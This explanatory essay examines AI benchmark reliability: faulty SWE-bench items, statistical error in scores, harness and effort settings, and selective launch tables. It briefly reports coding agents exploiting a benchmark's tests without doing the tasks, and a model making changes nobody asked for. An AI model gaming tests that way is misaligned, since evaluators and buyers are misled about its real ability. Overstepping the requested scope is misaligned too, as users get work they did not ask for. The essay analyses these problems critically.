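The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, raised objections. It also reported an independent audit of the full set, in which 15–24% of the items were judged unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026 because some agents had exploited the test instead of doing the tasks. With a different benchmark in its place, OpenAI's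 Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

OpenAI then published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 items for closer review. AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, with a researcher making the final decision. Engineers, with five assigned to each item, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. In one case described by The Decoder, the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name another replacement.

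The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with the audit. About 30 of the 200 broken items had tests that were too lax, which made them easier to pass. The other 170 or so had tests or instructions that should make a good solution fail. A model that failed all 170 and solved everything else would score about 77%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original code, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

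Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, concludes from this history that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He wants publishers to disclose audit results, hidden requirements and checks for leaks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. With these disclosures, readers could have seen how much of a model's lead on either benchmark came from the faulty items.

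### Giving every model the same practice

None of these audits deals with a model that has practised the type of task without seeing the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. Other athletes took up altitude training, and the organisers did not ban it.

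They tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time that developers began to describe such practices in their reports. To compare models that had used the same amount of computing, they fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches the threshold c, and α is how fast accuracy rises with log C after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal training computing. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

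Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models further on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models' rankings also changed. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places, and one moved 21.

The obvious weakness of the GSM8K result is that 600,000 mathematics problems teach mathematics as well as familiarity with the test, so the older models may have caught up by learning a skill the newer ones already had. A second experiment, which changed only the format, is more persuasive evidence that the newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests, with little sign that they knew more. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when each possible answer was scored by the probability the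 model gave it. When the researchers listed the options as A, B, C and D, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU and scored its answers by probability, the lead there disappeared.

A follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), gave 61 models equal practice for each of 24 benchmarks. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed. The average tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time before equal practice and 88% after it.

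Giving models equal practice requires suitable training material, which many tests lack. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that a model's accuracy on one mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on which dataset they trained it on. Their alternative needs only one question with its answer, to teach the model the format. The model then practises on the test's own questions, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often, without revealing the right one.

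Wang and Heckel applied this to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and to versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. Those versions led the original by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished after practice. The 27 points come from scores in earlier papers, so differences in testing may account for some of the change. The practice used the test's own questions, but models did nearly as well on questions held back from it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's solutions, kept its lead, so at least some of the reported progress in reasoning was real.

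Whether this matters to a buyer depends on how they plan to use the model. A buyer who will train it further for a particular job wants to know how good it can become, and comparing models after equal practice gives a better answer. A buyer who uses the model as it comes benefits from the developer's preparation if the work resembles the test. All three studies used fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, and outsiders usually can't retrain a company's flagship model this way.

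### When rankings survive and when they don't

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that buyers mostly need to know which model is better, and that the order of image models held up on ImageNot. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a closer comparison. They followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet and tested existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The new accuracy was roughly

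new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both in percent. A model with 60% on the old test would get about 46% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 69%. The better model loses less.

The drop could have come partly from models fitted too closely to the old images and partly from new images that were slightly harder. Chance could account for only about a point of it. The later models' scores fell least, but if close fitting were to blame they should have fallen furthest, because researchers had had more time to tune those models. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were harder, and that years of competition on one public test had produced real progress.

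The models' ranking was less steady at the top. The model in first place on the old test came third on the new one, and the model in fourth place, which had trailed it by only 0.4 points, came first. This hardly matters to a researcher choosing between an old method and a new one, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants to advertise the best model in the world.

Researchers using ImageNet also generally trained their models on the same public images, so nobody was much better prepared than anyone else. Language benchmarks have lost this advantage. When preparation differs, a weaker model will outscore a stronger one if its extra gain from preparation is larger than the real gap between them. This can easily happen among the leading models, where the gap is often small. Equal preparation can't reverse a ranking this way, however much it inflates the scores. A company can gain a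 further advantage by entering the best of several private versions on a leaderboard.

Rankings of language models sometimes survive a correction to the benchmark. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined a coding benchmark of 98 larger tasks, 25 of which had tests that depended on names or file locations the model could not have inferred. Parts of the code with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed the scores but left the ranking largely the same, probably because the faults hurt most agents to a similar degree. By contrast, the average shift of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking came from a difference in preparation that helped some models far more than others.

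A correct ranking is also not enough when a decision depends on the score itself. OpenAI uses coding evaluations in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A model that ranks third can still be capable enough to need those safeguards.

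## Deciding whether a gap between two scores is real

Suppose two models were prepared in the same way for a 500-item test, and model A scored 82% while model B scored 80%. A may be better, but it may also have been lucky with the items, or its developer may have run it with better tools. It makes sense to check luck first, because a rough check needs only the two scores and the number of items.

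### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark's items are a sample of the similar items its makers could have written, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to estimate the typical size of this chance error, called the standard error.

Suppose a model has probability p of getting any one item right. Each item adds 1 to its total with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of one item is

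p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent items add up, so the total over n items has variance np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points. A score of 90% on 30 items, the number in one year's AIME, has a standard error of 5.5 points.

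About 95% of the time, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true ability on such items. For the 500-item test, that gives a range of 76.5% to 83.5%. For the 30-item test, it gives 79% to an impossible 101%, because the rule relies on an approximation that fails for small tests and extreme scores. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for such cases, gives 74% to 97%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and found that bootstrapping, a popular method that resamples the results, often gives unreliable ranges too. His software doesn't print statistics for fewer than 15 items.

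The standard error is a lower limit on the uncertainty, since benchmark makers rarely choose their items at random. It is also calculated as if the grading were correct. Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and if that grader favours long answers, a long-winded model gets an advantage that adding more items won't remove. Arawjo found that researchers can get false positives from such grades even when the grader agrees closely with people. He recommends having people grade some of the answers, using their grades to estimate the grader's bias, and correcting the comparison for it.

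### Comparing two models on the same items

If the scores of 82% and 80% came from separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the gap would be

√(1.7² + 1.8²) = 2.5 points

But A and B were tested on the same items. If many of those items happened to be easy, both scores rose, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that effect. A paired comparison makes use of this by including only the items on which the models differ.

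Suppose models A and B take the same 500-item benchmark. A alone solves 30 items, B alone solves 20, and both succeed or both fail on the other 450. A's lead is (30 − 20)/500, or 2 percentage points. Each of the 50 items on which the models differ shifts the lead by one item in either direction, so the standard error is about √50/500, or 1.4 points. If the models were equally good, those 50 items would split like coin tosses, and the split would be at least as lopsided as 30 to 20 about one time in five. The result is therefore only weak evidence that A is better.

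The table shows how large the gap between two models scoring around 80% must be to exceed 1.96 standard errors when each model is run once. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on individual items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap needed without pairing | Gap needed with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 20 points | 14 points |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 10 points | 7 points |
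| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |

Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how counting wins can mislead. Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon leads on the third by 2.5. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, because it comes from 5,000 items. One of Dreadnought's leads comes from 164 items, and the other comes from a benchmark that repeats the same questions in several languages.

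He also calculates that a test needs 969 items to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time. But he puts the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on an item at 1/9, when his own figures give 1/12. With that correction, his formula gives about 730 items. To detect a gap of 1 point, a test would need nine times as many, or about 6,500. Coding benchmarks with a hundred or so tasks are far smaller than that.

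### Related items and repeated runs

The formula for the standard error assumes that items are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. If each group contains m items whose results have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)r)

MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. In tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when he ignored this grouping and 1.62 when he allowed for it. The increase corresponds to an r of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test, allowing for grouping tripled the standard error, so its 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

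Models also give different answers when they take the same test again. If a tester averages K runs, the variance of the score is

(V + W/K)/n

where V measures how much the items differ in difficulty for the model and W is the average variance between runs on a single item. More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to certain, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. He warns against treating repeated answers to one question as if they were answers to different questions.

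Anthropic, where Miller works, may have counted repeated runs of the same task as independent results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with stricter and looser safeguards) covers Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that models carry out by typing commands. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 15 runs per task, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 10, with reported standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. The simple formula gives 1.6 points for all 990 of Fable's runs and 1.9 for the 660 Mythos runs. With only 66 separate tasks and the spread of difficulty in Miller's example, Fable's standard error would be about 3.8 points. For a related test of 70 scientific tasks, the same card gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points and explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks.

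Even so, Anthropic deserves credit for printing these figures. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* omit standard errors, as do most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Launch tables also rarely include item-by-item results, so a reader usually can't make the paired comparison and has to use the wider margin.

### When the models ran under different conditions

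In March 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Opus had scored 86.8% on MMLU, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The gap of 0.4 points is about one standard error if the two scores are independent. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, also found that the GPT-4 figure was a year old. OpenAI had since released better versions, called GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan still thought, from using the models, that Claude 3 was slightly better than any GPT-4 model. Claude 3 may have been the better model, but the MMLU comparison was poor evidence for that.

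OpenAI then launched GPT-4o with an MMLU score of 88.7%. The model had reasoned step by step before answering, but OpenAI compared its score with those of rival models that had not. According to Chan, GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' conditions, so the change in method added 1.5 points, and without it GPT-4o led Claude 3 Opus by 0.4 points.

For models that carry out long tasks, the harness can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model saves. The second retains the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the second.

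OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the same two features raised an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI therefore knew how much these features mattered, but its launch table for Astra compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol scored in the standard harness. A footnote mentioned Astra's changed settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the mismatched comparison spread widely and that TNW had published it too. Astra was still much better than Sol in the standard harness, scoring 62.7% against 7.8%, but part of the advertised gap came from the change in harness.

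Which harness is fairer depends on what the reader wants to know. OpenAI argues that its settings match the way customers use its products, and a buyer probably wouldn't want a model to forget its reasoning after every move. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare companies' models under the same conditions, but it now publishes both scores. SWE-bench similarly keeps one leaderboard for complete systems and another where every model uses the same minimal harness. Scores for complete systems are more useful for choosing a product, while scores from a shared harness are a better starting point for judging which model is more capable.

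Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, can be nearly as important. With ARC's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. More effort doesn't always help. On version 1.1 of Cognition's FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, because at higher settings it made small changes nobody had asked for. OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort" for each benchmark, so its table may combine settings that no single user would choose. Taking the highest of several scores also tends to favor scores that were raised by chance.

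### More attempts and votes

Some published scores are based on several attempts at each item. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. It solved far fewer, so it must have kept failing many of the same tasks.

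A score that counts success within four attempts is useful when something can check the answers, as a test suite can for code. The single-attempt score is more relevant to a user who gets one answer and can't check it.

In voting, the tester collects many answers to each problem and submits the most common one. This can raise a score even if nothing checks the answers before submission. Suppose a model gets an AIME problem right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread over many numbers. A single attempt usually fails, but a vote over 64 attempts will almost always pick the right answer. Voting won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

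A difference in scoring methods caused a public dispute in February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3. Its AIME 2025 chart showed Grok 3 reasoning models ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected that xAI had scored its own models on their most common answer over 64 attempts but left out the equivalent score for o3-mini-high, which was ahead on single attempts. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Even with matching methods, the comparison would have rested on 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

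Companies now also sell modes that run several copies of a model on one problem. *Life After Llama* reports that Artificial Analysis measured Meta's first Muse Spark model at 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, which put it behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta reported 58% in its "contemplating" mode, which runs multiple agents in parallel, according to Data Phoenix. Different testers produced the two scores, so the mode may not account for the whole 18-point gap, but a buyer still needs to know which mode the price covers.

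### The launches of September 2026

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026, the same week as major announcements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). All four companies published a score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Marie notes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) that readers of the score tables might conclude that Meta now had the best coding model and that Fable 5.1 was far behind.

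| Model | DeepSWE score | Reasoning effort | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Maximum | mini-SWE-agent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Whichever scored highest | Not named in the launch post |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Maximum | Not named in the system card |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.7%. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), the source of the detail about Meta's harness, also reports that customers could not yet use the maximum setting because Meta was still testing its safety.

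With 113 tasks, a score of 75% from one run has a standard error of 4.1 points. Averaging four or five runs and comparing the models task by task might reduce the standard error of the gap between two models to about 3 points. Meta's lead of 1.3 points over OpenAI is less than half of that, so these scores cannot rank Muse Spark, Astra and Gemini. Fable 5.1's deficit of 8 points is harder to explain by chance.

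The gap could still come from the set-up or the grading. Anthropic says that DeepSWE's hidden tests are often written for one particular solution, and that they failed some of Fable's code for being more thorough than required. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, says the tests check what the code does, whatever its design. Anthropic has an interest in explaining away a low score, and it doesn't say how many tasks this affected. In November its next model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.3%, according to the tracking site LLM Reference, which notes that Anthropic again didn't name the harness.

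The public leaderboard run by Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, offers a better comparison. Epoch AI explains that each model on it runs the full set four times with the same harness. A timeout counts as a failure, but a fault in the provider's service does not.

A third model that appears in both companies' tables can reveal unequal test conditions. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 50.3% in Meta's table and 26.9% in OpenAI's, so the two companies must have used different versions of the test or run it differently. Meta reported 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3, slightly below Opus 5, while OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra, well above Opus 5. Comparing scores across the tables therefore gives the wrong order, with Muse Spark 8 points ahead of Astra.

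Sometimes a footnote explains why the same model has different scores on the same benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses ordinary computer programs, Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI says it used only the tasks that work offline, and that Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading.

OpenAI also gave Astra an extra instruction on FrontierCode, asking for "clean, mergeable code" and no unrelated changes. Fable 5.1 had lost marks for unrelated changes. Anthropic had found that a similar instruction reduced them, but reported its score without it. Astra led by 0.9 points on the larger version of the test. OpenAI says that the wording resembles what its coding product, Codex, already uses and that it did not tune the wording for the test. The score is therefore a fair guide to how Astra performs in Codex, but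 it is a poor basis for claiming that Astra is a better programmer than Fable 5.1.

Marie sees nothing improper in quoting a rival's published score, but he warns that a company may tune the set-up for its new model and then compare the result with older or less favourable results for rivals' models. Some companies take precautions. For the first Muse Spark, Meta promised in its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* to use the higher of a rival's own figure and the one Meta got when it tried to reproduce it. This protects rivals from a bad test run, but it doesn't make the conditions equal.

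Some gaps in that week's tables were too large to dismiss as noise. On the benchmark of 70 scientific tasks, Astra scored 64.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. If OpenAI's standard error was similar to Anthropic's, this 12-point gap is about twice the standard error of the difference. But Astra's 2.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is well within the noise.

### How close the leading models are

One measure of how far the leaders have drawn together comes from Arena. On this website, people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. Stanford HAI reports that the top four companies' models were within 25 rating points of one another in March 2026, compared with about 97 a year earlier. For a rating gap of d, the formula used in chess gives the higher-rated model an expected share of the votes of

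1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating gap of 97 points means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, and a gap of 25 points means about 54%. With thousands of votes, a 25-point gap can be statistically significant, but someone who picked the lower-rated model would barely notice. On tests of tax, legal and financial work, the AI Index found that as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models. Many benchmarks are too small to detect a 3-point gap reliably, let alone rank 15 models within it.

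A reader who wants to compare two scores needs to know:

- **The items.** How many there are, whether they come in related groups, and whether both models faced the same ones. Anthropic, for example, had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark before using it.
- **The chance error.** Ideally this is the standard error of the gap from a paired comparison. The standard error of each score is the next best thing.
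- **The attempts.** How many runs there were, and whether the score is an average, the best result or a vote.
- **The models.** The exact version of each, the reasoning effort, and whether customers can buy that setting.
- **The harness.** Whether both models used the same one, and any added instructions or changed limits.
- **The grading.** Who or what marked the answers, and what happened to refusals, timeouts and technical faults. When OpenAI ran a health benchmark on Fable 5.1, it used Opus 5's answers wherever Anthropic's safeguards blocked Fable's.
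- **The tester.** Who ran each model and when, including any rival's score that the company copied from somewhere else.

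## Reading the benchmark table in a launch announcement

A launch table can mislead even if the company ran every test fairly and reported every score correctly, because the company chose which tests to include.

Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each company runs both models on the same 20 benchmarks. The results are independent, and there are no ties. Each model has an even chance of winning each benchmark, so each should win about ten. There is an 88% chance that both models win at least seven. Each company can then publish an accurate table of seven benchmarks with its own model first in every row.

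If an outsider had fixed the seven tests in advance, a given one of these models would have only a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven. Winning them all is therefore good evidence when an outsider picked the tests, but very weak evidence when the company picked them from a longer list.

The winning margins will look respectable too. If chance moves the gap between the models by about 3 points on each test, and these errors follow a normal distribution, the average lead in the rows that a model wins is

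3 × √(2/π) ≈ 2.4 points

Real models are rarely equal, but the weaker one still wins some tests. If one model has a 70% chance of winning each of 20 tests, its rival will win six on average, which is enough to fill a short table. Real tests are not independent either. A model that wins one coding test will probably win the next, so a company's wins may be concentrated in one field, and the company can build its announcement around that field.

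The choice of rival models also matters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the model led on all seven tests in the launch table, according to Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1*. The table compared it with two of Anthropic's own models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, and only one from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The wins may well have been fair, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched the same week, beat Fable 5.1 by 12 points on one of the seven tests.

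### What 11 developers chose to show in 2025

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, went through the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European and four are Chinese. The researchers recorded every benchmark that the announcements mentioned and found 231 different ones. (The announcements for 27 of the models mentioned none.)

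Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose their tests independently, two random releases would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

Some of this variation is harmless. The sample includes models that produce images, audio or video, and companies have no reason to run a video test on a model that only writes text. New tests also replace old ones that are no longer useful, and 71.9% of the benchmarks in the sample were less than about three years old. The 63.2% means that a buyer comparing two announcements will often find few benchmarks in common, but it doesn't measure how often companies avoid a comparison.

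Even when companies use the same test, they may categorize it differently. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all listed it under "reasoning". xAI first listed it under coding and later under "cost-efficient intelligence", while Alibaba presented it as a test of instruction following in one release and of "text" in another. A buyer who reads only the category headings could count the same coding score as evidence of several abilities.

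GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, has moved further from its original purpose. Its makers wanted questions for experiments in "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to check answers they could not work out themselves. Western developers now highlight GPQA Diamond more than any other benchmark, usually as a test of reasoning or knowledge.

### How general the general tests are

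GPQA Diamond is also one of five popular tests that Baack and colleagues class as "general knowledge application". At least one of the five appeared in 74.5% of the releases. The makers describe the tests' aims in broad terms, but the subjects the tests cover vary a good deal. The shares below are sums of figures from Baack and colleagues' subject breakdowns.

| Benchmark | Science, mathematics, computing and engineering | Humanities, law and social sciences |
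|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 100% | 0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 82% (includes some medicine) | 9% |
| MMMU | 49% | 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 30% |
| MMLU | 33% | 44% |

Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. Across all five tests, 30.4% of the questions are in science (about a third of them in mathematics), 18.8% are in humanities and social sciences, and 3.1% are in art and design.

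Baack and colleagues conclude that all five benchmarks focus heavily on science and technical subjects. This is clearly true of GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam but overstated for MMLU, the oldest of the five. Unfortunately for buyers, leading companies have mostly stopped reporting MMLU. In the 2025 sample, it ranked 35th among benchmarks reported for models whose weights are secret, while GPQA Diamond ranked first.

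Known faults did not seem to stop companies from citing a benchmark. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of the test in the sample came after that report. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up only 18% of the questions, so if the 29% holds for all of those, about 5% of the whole test is doubtful. A company could reasonably keep using it, preferably with a warning.

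### What the study can establish

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks in announcements more as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress than as standard measurements. They describe the benchmarks as "marketing tools as much as they serve a scientific process." They add that none of the 231 benchmarks was a test of bias, safety or resistance to malicious instructions.

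The study covers a single year, so it provides little evidence about trends. People who work in industry make up 43.9% of benchmark authors in the whole sample and 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025. (For benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, the figures are 52.3% and 64.5%.) The difference could mean that industry's share of authorship is growing, or that academic benchmarks stay in use longer, since the sample includes older benchmarks only if companies still used them in 2025. Baack and colleagues also treat SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark, although OpenAI published it in August 2024.

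One researcher assigned the benchmarks to categories, and the other two reviewed the results. This has little effect on the count of companies that used each test, but it matters more for claims about which abilities companies emphasise. The study also leaves out system cards, the long technical documents that some companies publish alongside a model. Companies usually put their safety results there, so the absence of safety tests from announcements does not show that nobody ran them.

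A count of benchmarks also can't tell a buyer why a company left one out. The company may have skipped a test because its model did badly, because every model now gets nearly full marks, or because nobody there thought to run it, and the table looks the same in each case. A missing row hardly stands out when there are 231 benchmarks. If only ten were in use, a suspicious buyer could treat every missing row as a bad score, and companies would have a good reason to fill the rows in.

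### Versions and bar charts

A column in the table may also show scores for a model that most customers cannot buy. Anthropic sells Fable to anyone, but it offers Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, only to customers it has vetted. R&D World (2026) collected figures from the system card for the June 2026 versions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. The version most customers could buy therefore led GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points, compared with 4.6 points for Mythos.

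In a launch chart, it is safer to read the numbers and ignore the bars, because the choice of vertical axis can exaggerate or hide a difference. On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1% was about 15% higher than GPT-6 Astra's 42.8%. If a designer started the axis at 40%, Fable's bar would be more than three times as tall as Astra's. But an axis that starts at zero can hide a real improvement. On a full scale, a rise from 95% to 97.5% is barely visible, although the model now makes half as many mistakes.

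### Benchmarks that developers make or pay for

Developers choose among other people's tests and also create their own. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used for its own models. Just over half dated from 2025, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

A company that writes a test knows before anyone else what earns a high score. It can train its model for that, and it can withhold the test if the model does badly. But good tests are expensive to make, and AI companies have the money and a clear idea of where current models fail. They also sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on their own models or tests. Cognition's model came last of six on the second version of the company's FrontierCode test, and OpenAI found and published many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

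Outside readers can see who wrote a test, but finding out who paid for it is harder, as the dispute over FrontierMath showed.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with help from more than 60 mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on it. OpenAI's marketing included a bar chart comparing that score with the previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* shows.

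OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. Epoch AI then announced the partnership and updated its paper, but it admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it did not explain then who owned the problems or who could see them.

Those details came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He confirmed in a reply to the post that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions". He cited two safeguards: OpenAI's verbal agreement not to train on the material, and a holdout set of problems OpenAI had not seen,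 which Epoch AI could use to check a model's score independently.

The second safeguard, the holdout set, was not ready. *bruce's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a statement by Elliot Glazer, who led the project, that the set did not exist yet. Outsiders therefore had only an unwritten promise to rely on when OpenAI published its 25.2% score.

Having access to the problems does not mean that OpenAI trained on them, and much or all of the jump from 2.0% may have been real progress. But even without training on the problems, a company could run several versions of a model on them and release the one that did best, or notice which branches of mathematics needed more work. OpenAI's rivals did not have access to these problems, which made up much of the benchmark, so FrontierMath was not an equal test of o3 and a Google model.

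Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists its donors, with dates, amounts and in some cases purposes. One entry is a $70,000 grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. OpenAI remained a customer and commissioned another set of even harder problems, this time openly. Disclosure lets readers decide how far to discount a score, but equal competition still requires problems that no competitor has seen.

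### The launch of Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its launch table has 15 rows of scores, and by Franzen's count, one of the two new models leads on 13 of them.

That count includes two ways of scoring the same test of office work, AA-Briefcase. It also includes a win for Anthropic whenever either version of its model comes first, and the leads in cybersecurity and protein design belong to Mythos, which ordinary customers cannot buy. Several rows have no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newest model, which was still in limited release. On FrontierCode 2.0, where Carbon does have a score, it and Anthropic's model ran at different levels of effort.

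The table also includes two results where Fable lost. Carbon beat it on a business automation test, 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic's own cheaper model, Opus 5.5, came out slightly ahead of Fable on AA-Briefcase when graders compared the models' work directly.

The cost figures in the 264-page system card do the most to change how the results should be interpreted. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 at the second-highest effort setting, xhigh, at an average cost of $14.19 per task. At the highest setting, as Aleinikov (2026) points out in *Claude Fable 5.2*, it scored 45.7% and cost $44.70 per task. A customer who chose the highest setting, expecting at least the advertised score, would have paid about three times as much for a lower one.

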